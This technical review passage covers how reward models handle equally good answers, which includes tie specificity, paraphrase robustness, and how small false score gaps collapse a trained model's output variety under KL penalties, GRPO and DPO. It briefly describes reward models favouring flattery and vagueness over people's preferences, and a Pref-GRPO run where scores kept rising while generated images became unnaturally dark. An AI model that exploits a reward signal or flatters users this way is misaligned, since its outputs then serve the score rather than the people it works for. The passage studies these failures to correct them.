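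One could argue that Djokovic is the better answer because people who ask this question expect a singles champion. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute such preferences to personal context or interpretation rather than quality. Either way, the 18-point difference is hard to defend, because on the Bradley-Terry scale it means odds of about 65 million to one in Djokovic's favor.

To measure the fault, they split accuracy into two quantities. Let $u$ be the true quality of an answer, in whole steps, and let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance below which a score difference counts as a tie. Then

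$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r_A > r_B + \epsilon \mid u_A > u_B\big), \qquad \text{Spec}(\epsilon) = P\big(|r_A - r_B| \le \epsilon \mid u_A = u_B\big)$$

Discriminative ability is the chance of recognising the better answer, and specificity is the chance of treating equal answers as equal. A benchmark without pairs of equal answers measures only discriminative ability. On the Wimbledon question, with a tolerance of 0.008, the other reward model, ArmoRM, separated 7 of the 12 pairs of a right and a wrong answer and treated 3 of the 16 equally good pairs as ties.

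A reward model can have perfect discriminative ability and no specificity at all. Suppose each step in quality is worth $s$ points and every answer's score also contains an error somewhere between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. Errors of that size can never put a worse answer above a better one. But two equally good answers will almost never get exactly the same score. If the errors are spread evenly over that range, then for neighbouring levels of quality and a tolerance of $\epsilon$ steps,

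$$D(\epsilon) = 1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{Spec}(\epsilon) = \epsilon\,(2 - \epsilon)$$

With no tolerance, the reward model ranks every unequal pair correctly but treats no equal pair as a tie. At a tolerance of half a step, it identifies 87.5% of the better answers and 75% of the ties. The average of these two rates peaks at 5/6, at a tolerance of two thirds of a step, so no tolerance identifies every better answer and every tie. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that grouping the scores into a few levels can do both if the boundaries fall between the levels of quality, but a developer doesn't know those levels in advance.

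The same imaginary reward model shows why the second Ties test is useful. Suppose a step is worth 2 points and the model is given seven right answers that are one step above seven wrong ones. It always passes the first test but will usually fail the second, because the expected spread among the right answers is 1.5 points and the expected gap between right and wrong answers is only 0.5.

### Judges that give ratings from 1 to 10

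A reward model's score can be almost any number, so two different texts rarely get exactly the same one. Exact ties are common when a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, because only ten ratings are possible. Malik and colleagues tested many such models and found that they tended to give several of the four answers to a prompt the same rating.

Outside the Ties subset, only one of the four answers is right, so a judge that gives the top rating to more than one answer has failed to single out the right one. The benchmark gives half a point if the right answer ties for the top rating with one wrong answer, and a quarter if all four tie, which is the expected score from guessing. Coarse ratings can help when a question has several right answers. A judge that gives every colour of the rainbow a 9 and every other colour a 3 has zero spread among the right answers.

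Whole-number ratings record a tie whenever two answers round to the same number, so two answers rated 9 can differ in quality, while a 9 and an 8 can be nearly equal. If a judge rounds a finer impression of quality, two answers that differ by 0.8 points on the finer scale get the same rating 20% of the time, and two that differ by 0.2 points get different ratings 20% of the time. Coarse ratings also do not guarantee a good Ties score. Language models acting as judges had both the highest and the lowest Ties scores among the 21 leading models, although some of them may have done better when they picked an answer than when they gave ratings.

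Developers can also instruct a judge to score answers the way the Ties subset rewards. *Reflective Context Learning* (2026) instructs a judge to keep the scores of correct answers close together and to reserve larger gaps for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. A trained reward model takes no such instructions, so developers have to change its training data or its loss.

A judge that only names the best answer cannot express a tie. *VERA* (2026) tests judges of this kind and warns that its results on the Ties prompts are not comparable with the published scores, because those depend on score margins. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits the Ties subset because it doesn't fit the evaluation.

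Researchers disagree about whether exact ties are desirable. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) compares a reward that adds up points from a checklist with a new reward that produces fewer ties, and counts the lower share of tied pairs as an advantage. The argument for this view is that reinforcement learning cannot learn from equal scores. Viswanathan and colleagues accept that scores must vary, but argue that variation helps only when answers differ in quality and does harm when they are equally good. If they are right, the share of tied pairs is a poor measure by itself, because it does not distinguish a tie between two synonyms from a tie between a right and a wrong answer.

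### The same answer in other words

"Red" and "green" are equally correct, but they are different answers, and a person could prefer one colour to the other. Rewording is closer to the case of "big" and "large". In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered prompts and answers from the original RewardBench in 28 ways. Some alterations were paraphrases by a language model, such as "Shark and dolphin" for "Dolphin and shark". Others added typing errors, put quotation marks around the text, or replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. A few were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of a correct program.

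Ideally, a reward model would give a text and its reworded version about the same score. Wu and colleagues mostly tested a weaker condition: whether the model still preferred the right answer in a pair after both answers were altered. They did so because an alteration can also make the style worse, which would justify a lower score.

All ten leading reward models tested became less accurate, and some did worse than guessing on certain alterations. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every right answer gives its result in one format and every wrong answer in another. Swapping the two formats could reduce a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, because the model had partly relied on the format to pick the right answer.

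Rankings understate how much rewording changes the scores, because a ranking reverses only if the scores shift by more than the gap between them. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points, and rewording shifts each score at random with a standard deviation of 1. The ranking reverses only 8% of the time, although each score moves by 0.8 points on average. A reward model that passes a ranking test may therefore still give paraphrases clearly different scores.

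The remedy was to add a penalty to the training loss for scoring a text and its paraphrase differently. This works like a tie label that no rater has to supply. Wu and colleagues compared a reward model trained this way with one trained normally:

| Category | Training | Original accuracy | After alterations | Drop | Drop on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 5.0 |
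| Chat | With penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Chat Hard | With penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Safety | With penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 | 4.9 |
| Reasoning | With penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 15.8 | 5.5 |

The penalty reduced the drop in every category, even though the reward model had trained only on paraphrases and most of the alterations were of other kinds. It also lowered accuracy on the original texts by 2 to 6 points. On safety, the penalised model was less accurate than the standard one even on the altered texts. On paraphrases, the improvement was large for chat and safety, slight for the harder chat questions and absent for reasoning.

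Accuracy may have fallen because small changes in wording sometimes matter. *RM-Bench* (2024) includes pairs of responses that differ by a single word but have completely different meanings. A penalty that brings the scores of paraphrases closer together may do the same to these pairs, especially if the language model that wrote the paraphrases occasionally changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues nevertheless found the penalised model more useful for improving a language model's outputs. The resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons with outputs from standard training.

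### Features that models favour more than people do

A reward model can also score two answers differently because one has a feature that raises its score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied five such features: length, lists and other structure, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. They wrote pairs of responses in which one version had more of a feature, and compared preference models' choices with people's. The models chose the version with more of the feature in over 60% of cases, and their choices differed from people's about 40% of the time.

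If a reward model had simply learned its raters' habits, it would favour these features as much as people do. In the training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people's choices correlated slightly negatively with the features, while a strong reward model's choices correlated clearly positively with them. Some of the false preference must therefore arise in training or come from other data, so better raters alone would not remove it.

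*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 human judgements for each example in a study of open-ended questions, where many different answers are acceptable. Reward models' scores followed human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality, so the order in which the models put such answers carries little information about what people prefer. This does not establish that reward models handle near-equal answers especially badly. Some decline is inevitable because any two measures correlate less over a narrow range, just as height predicts success at basketball poorly among professionals.

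### How other pairs set the score gap between near-copies

As Xie and colleagues showed, near-identical outputs produce weak updates, because the update to the score layer is proportional to the distance between their internal representations. The effect on the pair's own score difference shrinks even faster. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate $\lambda$, one label changes the weights of the score layer by

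$$\lambda\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,(h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}).$$

The score difference is the product of these weights with the same vector, $h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}$, so it changes by

$$\lambda\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\lVert h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rVert^2.$$

The distance is now squared, so if the "big" and "large" replies are a tenth as far apart as an average pair, a click on "large" changes their score difference by only a hundredth as much as a click would for an average pair.

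Labels on other pairs do more. A label on a second pair changes the score difference of the first by

$$\lambda\,\sigma(-\Delta_2)\,D_1 D_2 \cos\varphi,$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two distances, $\Delta_2$ is the second pair's score difference and $\varphi$ is the angle between the directions in which the pairs differ. Let the synonyms be 0.1 apart and the second pair 1 apart, with a cosine of 0.5 and equal scores within each pair. The label on the second pair then moves the synonyms' score difference five times as far as their own label does. In the earlier example where "large" is more common in careful replies, comparisons between other replies could therefore outweigh raters' labels on the synonyms.

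Recorded ties have the same weakness. At a false difference of 0.2, a soft label of 0.5 has a slope of 0.05, so one tie between the synonyms narrows the gap by a fiftieth of what the label on the second pair can add to it. Only a common synonym swap is likely to have enough ties to make up for this.

If the average distance is 1, Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, multiplies the synonyms' own update by ten, so their label counts twice as much as the second pair's. Xie and colleagues justify the extra weight by assuming that close pairs in a well-curated dataset mostly have a clear winner. The extra weight amplifies arbitrary labels, but it would also help a recorded tie close the gap between the synonyms' scores. NormBT and soft labels might therefore work well together, though nobody appears to have tested the combination.

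The calculation covers only the score layer, and it depends on how close two texts are inside the network, not on how similar they look to a reader. When Wu and colleagues replace a Latin "e" with a lookalike Cyrillic "е", a reader sees no change, but the network receives a different character. Two texts that no rater could tell apart may therefore be far apart inside the reward model, and the formula does not guarantee them similar scores.

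## What small score differences do to the trained language model

Suppose the trained reward model scores the elephant reply with "big" 0.2 points above the one with "large", although every rater judged them equally good. This error adds only 0.005 to the reward model's loss on the pair, but a language model trained on these scores may almost stop writing "large".

### From score differences to odds

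The best language model under the penalised objective multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Dividing one output's probability by another's removes the rescaling constant:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If the scores are equal, the last factor is 1, so a reference model that chooses "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40% of the time passes on the same 60:40 split, whatever the value of β. A lead of 0.2 for "big" multiplies the odds by 7.4 at β = 0.1 and by 55 at β = 0.05. The table shows how often the trained model would then choose "big":

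| Score lead of "big" | Predicted share of raters choosing "big" | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.01 | 50.25% | 60% | 62% | 65% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 62% | 80% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 65% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If the error favours "large" instead, 60:40 turns into 17:83 at β = 0.1 and 3:97 at β = 0.05.

The raters' predicted odds are $e^{\Delta}$, so the factor $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ is those odds raised to the power 1/β, which is 10 when β = 0.1. If habit leads 55% of indifferent raters to pick "big", the language model's odds of using "big" are therefore multiplied by $(55/45)^{10}$, or about 7.4.

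GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, 2025) use the same ratio to find when two outputs become equally likely. The output that is less common under the reference model needs a score lead of β times the logarithm of the reference odds. For odds of 60:40 and β = 0.1, that lead is 0.04, which is one standard error for a score difference estimated from about 2,400 labels. In a small simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1, they predicted that the two outputs would switch places as the more likely one at β = 0.132, and the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

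They also point out that a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common, makes the better-scored output more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely before training. No user would ever see the alternative. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents "mode collapse", the loss of all but a few kinds of output, because the optimum gives a non-zero probability to everything the reference model could write. The two results are consistent, since a probability below 1 in $10^{43}$ is still non-zero.

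### Should the model keep the reference odds or match the raters?

Even a reward model with perfectly equal scores leaves a question open. The raters split 50:50 between the two words, while the 60:40 split comes from whatever text the reference model learned from. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that the trained model should reproduce the raters' split. They call this preference matching and define it as

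$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

This makes the model choose between any two outputs with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so equal scores produce a 50:50 split and a false difference of 0.2 produces 55:45. Xiao and colleagues prove that only one penalty has this optimum, apart from terms that don't affect the result. With that penalty, the objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$, where the $-\log \pi$ term rewards the model for spreading its probability. This is the usual objective with β = 1 and a reference model that assigns every possible text the same probability.

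Their case for matching starts with two replies, one preferred by 51% of raters and the other by 49%. A model that only maximises the score will always give the first reply. They call this near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse", and they show that the usual penalty doesn't reliably prevent it, because it adds the reference model's biases to the raters' preferences. Even a reward model that represented the raters perfectly wouldn't solve the problem. The proportions can matter in practice. For example, a restaurant chain that asks whether to add a vegan dish needs to know whether 90% or 20% of its customers would want it.

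For synonyms, matching also limits the damage from errors, since a false score difference of 0.2 leads to a 55:45 split instead of 92:8. But there are several reasons not to match.

Raters who are indifferent between two outputs are not asking the model to produce them equally often. Someone who considers "big" and "large" equally good has no objection to a model that uses them 60:40, a split that may reflect how people normally describe elephants' ears. Matching makes the separate assumption that the model should produce each output in the same proportion as raters choose it.

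That assumption is clearly wrong when one reply is better. At a score difference of 2, a matching model would give the worse of two replies 12% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

Matching also depends on how many ways there are to word an answer. Suppose raters are indifferent between ten replies, nine that reword the answer about ears and one that recommends shade. Equal scores give each reply a 10% probability, so the model talks about ears 90% of the time, even though raters split evenly between ears and shade. Under the usual objective, the reference model's probabilities determine the combined weight of the nine rewordings.

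A more basic problem is that almost all possible texts are nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues applied their objective directly to a small language model, OPT-1.3B, it stopped producing readable sentences. Its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, averaged more than 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard training. They then restricted matching to meaningful texts and penalised everything else heavily. With this version, the gap between the language model's probabilities and the method's target was smaller than after standard training, by 41% for OPT-1.3B and 29% for Llama 2 7B. This gap doesn't measure whether users prefer the resulting text.

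Matching makes more sense for divided opinions than for synonyms, but developers can't use the scores alone to distinguish them, because both can have a score difference of zero. If developers already know what split they want, they can train for it directly. *MaD-RL* (2026) does this with rewards that compare the model's answer frequencies with a known target.

### A liking for familiar text sharpens the reference odds

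Random errors favour "big" on some prompts and "large" on others. Typicality bias always favours whatever the reference model already finds likely. *Verbalized Sampling* represents it as a bonus of $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ on top of the output's real usefulness. Putting this score into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\left(r_{\text{true}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$$

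For two equally useful outputs, the last factor cancels, and the trained model's odds are the reference odds raised to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the power is 5, and odds of 60:40 become 88:12. Rare outputs lose the largest share of their probability. If a reference model gives four equally good answers to a question at rates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the trained model gives them at rates of 79%, 19%, 2.5% and less than 0.1%.

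These figures probably overstate the effect on synonyms, because the measured α of 0.57 applies to the average log-probability per token, so a one-word swap in a reply of $n$ tokens raises the odds only to the power $1 + \alpha/(n\beta)$. At β = 0.1, 60:40 becomes 69:31 in a sentence of six tokens and 61:39 in a reply of 100 tokens. The bias can have a much larger effect on one-word answers, or on two replies whose wording differs throughout.

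### Dividing by the spread of a group

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several outputs to the same prompt and compares them with each other. In its standard form, each output's advantage, which determines how strongly training promotes or suppresses it, is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Four equivalent outputs with scores of 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00 get advantages of 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 1, 2, 0 and 1 give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If all four scores were identical, training would not change the outputs' odds, but a difference of a thousandth of a point is enough to produce a full-size update.

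A clearly worse output in the group reduces this amplification. If the last score is −3 instead of 1.00, the other three get advantages between 0.57 and 0.58. The problem is therefore greatest when all the outputs in a group are about equally good, which may happen more often as the language model improves or its outputs become more alike.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, only the sign of the score difference affects the advantages. Suppose the model can only write the "big" reply or the "large" reply, and "big" scores higher by an error of any size, whether 0.2 or 0.0002. In a mixed group, "big" gets +1 and "large" gets −1, while two copies of the same reply get 0. If the model writes "big" with probability $p$, then "big" has an average advantage of $1 - p$ and "large" has one of $-p$, so the gap is always 1. Unless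 the developers change the penalty, training therefore moves the model toward the same odds as a score difference of 1 would, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of "big" over "large" by 22,000.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame this amplification for a failure in training image generators. Reward models gave similar images nearly the same scores, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores turned tiny gaps into what they call an "illusory advantage". A small consistent bias in the reward model can then determine the direction of the update. With one reward model, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, the colours became oversaturated.

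To fix this, they compare the images in each group pairwise and use each image's win rate as its reward. This improved the overall result on their own benchmark by 5.84 percentage points and reduced the drift towards odd images. But their win rate doesn't allow ties. If a judge ranks four equivalent images in a strict order, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These errors average out over many groups if the judge orders equivalent images at random, but not if it consistently ranks slightly darker ones higher. Counting a tie as half a win would give all four images the same win rate, and so an advantage of zero.

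Another remedy is to leave out the division, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group* does for all its methods. On a set of survey questions, the division made no clear difference with groups of two and gave slightly worse results with groups of four. The division necessarily amplifies small score differences, but how much this harms the text is less clear.

### Picking the best of N

When candidates differ only in using "big" or "large" and "large" scores slightly higher, best-of-N selection picks "large" whenever any candidate contains it. If the reference model writes "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40%, this happens with probability $1 - 0.6^N$, which is 87% for four candidates and 99.97% for sixteen. If the two score exactly the same and the developer breaks ties at random, the split stays at 60:40.

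Real candidates differ in many other ways, so a small false difference in score has much less effect on which one is selected. Suppose these other differences give the scores a standard deviation of 1, and "large" adds 0.2. Selecting the best of 16 then multiplies the odds of "large" by about 1.4, which changes them from 60:40 against to 52:48 against. At the optimum of the penalised objective, variation among other replies does not reduce the effect. For any two replies that differ only in this word, the factor is still 7.4 at β = 0.1. Selection also leaves the language model unchanged, unless the developers then train it on the winners.

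### Variety can disappear even when the scores are equal

GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer with a random whole number, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They used the usual penalty at several values of β, and in every run except one the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most runs this was 1, which the model had favoured before training.

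The two rewards were identical, so false score differences can't explain this result. The optimum doesn't fully explain it either, because it keeps the reference odds and so should never lead to a model that writes only 2. Some runs did end that way, so the training process must have contributed.

A simplified model shows how. Give each possible answer its own adjustable number and let the answers' probabilities depend on these numbers in the usual way. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty then changes the number for answer $i$ at a rate of

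$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Two right answers have the same $r_i$, but the more common one has a larger $\pi_i$ and gains faster as long as the model still makes mistakes. If the right answers start at 30% and 20% and a wrong one at 50%, the split between the right answers goes from 60:40 to about 83:17 by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%. Chance in which answers the model happens to sample can add to this or reverse it. The penalty pulls the odds back towards 60:40, but a weak penalty may do so too slowly.

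*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes mode collapse to maximizing the average reward, which the penalty only opposes. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. This suits rewards with a natural zero, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but Bradley-Terry scores have no such zero. Scores of 1.0 and 1.2 would give a 45:55 split, and adding 5 to both would change it to 49:51, although the predicted preference would stay the same.

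*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the direction of the Kullback-Leibler divergence that training minimises. The standard penalty, the reverse divergence, averages over the outputs of the model in training. The forward divergence averages over the reference model's outputs instead, and many researchers expect it to preserve variety better. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward penalty can also have an optimum with little variety, and that it too keeps the reference odds when rewards are equal. But for small false differences in reward, their formula for the forward penalty shifts the odds less. At a difference of 0.2, reference odds of 60:40 become 85:15 at β = 0.1 and 91:9 at β = 0.05, compared with 92:8 and 99:1 under the standard penalty.

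Their own remedy, which they call mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good output and chooses one good output $z$ as an anchor, usually the most likely one. Every output that scores at least τ then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\left(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$$

In the odds formula, this bonus exactly cancels the reference odds, so all good outputs become equally likely. It also replaces the original scores, so a false difference of 0.2 between "big" and "large" has no effect if both replies are above the threshold, but it does matter if the threshold falls between them. The least likely texts get the largest bonus, so the method relies on the reward model to score strange texts below the threshold. Because the method equalises the probabilities of individual texts, an answer that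 can be worded in more ways gets more of the total probability, as with preference matching.

In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA learned to give both answers about equally often. The results for a chatbot trained with a reward model were mixed:

| Training | Reward from a separate reward model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
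| None | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| MARA, standard penalty | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA increased the variety of word sequences, but it didn't restore the variety of meaning that training had removed. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 4.0 to 4.6, an increase of less than two standard errors.

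*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards variety directly by giving a bonus to replies that differ from others to the same prompt, if their quality is high enough. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, up from 18 before this training. The bonus depends on differences in meaning, so it would do little to bring back a synonym the model has stopped using.

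### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open models, through each stage of training. Two versions went through supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example replies), then DPO, then reinforcement learning. "Think" was trained to reason before answering, while "Instruct" answers directly. The researchers generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table shows how much this variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the original model's variety.

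| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Only the DPO stage used comparisons between outputs, so Bradley-Terry scores played no part in the reinforcement learning stage. That stage used rewards that a program can check and had no penalty for diverging from the reference model. It still removed 37% of the original variety in Instruct's answers to school mathematics problems, where correct answers get equal rewards.

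Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct outputs alone, 83% of the decline remained in a test of following instructions and 38% remained in a set of short programming tasks.

The outputs also came to express much the same content, while the variety of word sequences stayed about the same or increased. If false preferences between synonyms were the main cause, the wording should have become less varied too. This evidence isn't decisive. Text that repeats itself contains few distinct word sequences, so some of the increase may come from the trained models repeating themselves less. The measure is also too coarse to detect a single word such as "large" becoming rare.

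Supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use comparisons, can also make a model's outputs less varied. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found that the more closely a model fitted its example replies, the less varied its stories became, and that adding examples made this worse. They argue that the examples cover a narrower range of content than the text the model first learned from. They trained models to pick a topic and other features before writing, and kept fine-tuning from changing how the models made that choice. This prevented about 85% of the loss of variety in their largest model's stories.

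In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) found that more examples brought a model's variety closer to the right level. This seems to be the opposite result, but their examples were programs by many different people and answers from large surveys, which are already varied. In both studies, the model moved towards the variety of its examples.

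### A collapse that comparisons barely detect

Bradley-Terry training can also damage a language model in a way unrelated to unequal scores for equal outputs. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it does not directly penalize lowering both. When the scores come from the language model's own probabilities, as in DPO, lowering both moves probability to other texts.

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) traced such a failure inside the network. During training, the model's internal states shifted in nearly the same direction for both chosen and rejected outputs. In the runs they examined, this shift lowered the average log-probability per token by 15 to 65, but changed the difference between chosen and rejected outputs by less than 3. As the shift grew, it made a single token more and more likely. One Llama 2 model ranked the best of four replies first in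 99.5% of new cases, but mostly repeated the meaningless string "textt" when it wrote text itself. Adding the learned shift to an untrained copy reproduced the collapse, while adding random shifts of the same size did not.

With a loss based on the average log-probability per token, 14 of 17 base model families collapsed in this way. Ordinary DPO also caused a shift, but no collapse, even with three times the usual training. The mechanism therefore explains some dramatic failures better than it explains the gradual loss of variety in models that still write well. Tied pairs would probably not prevent this mechanism, because the losses for ties also depend only on the score difference.

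### How much can unequal scores explain?

For Olmo 3, the variety lost during DPO is a rough upper limit on the loss caused by false preferences between equal outputs. In Think, DPO removed 4 points of variety, while supervised fine-tuning removed 62. In Instruct, DPO removed 23 of the 66 points lost. False preferences can account for at most part of those 23 points, because DPO also removes outputs that really are worse. They are unlikely to explain more than a third of the loss in either version, and probably explain much less.

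The share could be higher in a model trained for longer on a reward model's scores with a weak penalty, or with advantages divided by the spread of the group's scores. An earlier study that Skobelev and colleagues cite found that such training reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference to it when models followed general instructions.

For particular words, unequal scores could explain far more. In Juzek and Ward's comparison of two versions of Llama 3.2, "nuanced" became 85 times as common after training. A score lead of 0.44 over the alternatives would be enough to produce this at β = 0.1, and a lead of 0.04 would be enough at β = 0.01. But the later version had also received supervised fine-tuning, which may have made the word more common without any scores. Raters' tastes probably didn't create such a lead, since people in the later experiment chose the texts with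 "nuanced" slightly less than half the time.

Developers with a reward model, the reference model and the language model trained with them could measure the contribution of unequal scores directly. For a few hundred pairs of synonyms, they could compute the score difference Δ between otherwise identical replies, and the change in the log-odds between the two words after training. If unequal scores make words disappear, the change for each pair should be close to Δ/β. If words disappear just as often when Δ is near zero, something else is the cause. The test wouldn't work for DPO, because its implied scores are calculated from the odds themselves, so the change would match Δ/β by definition.
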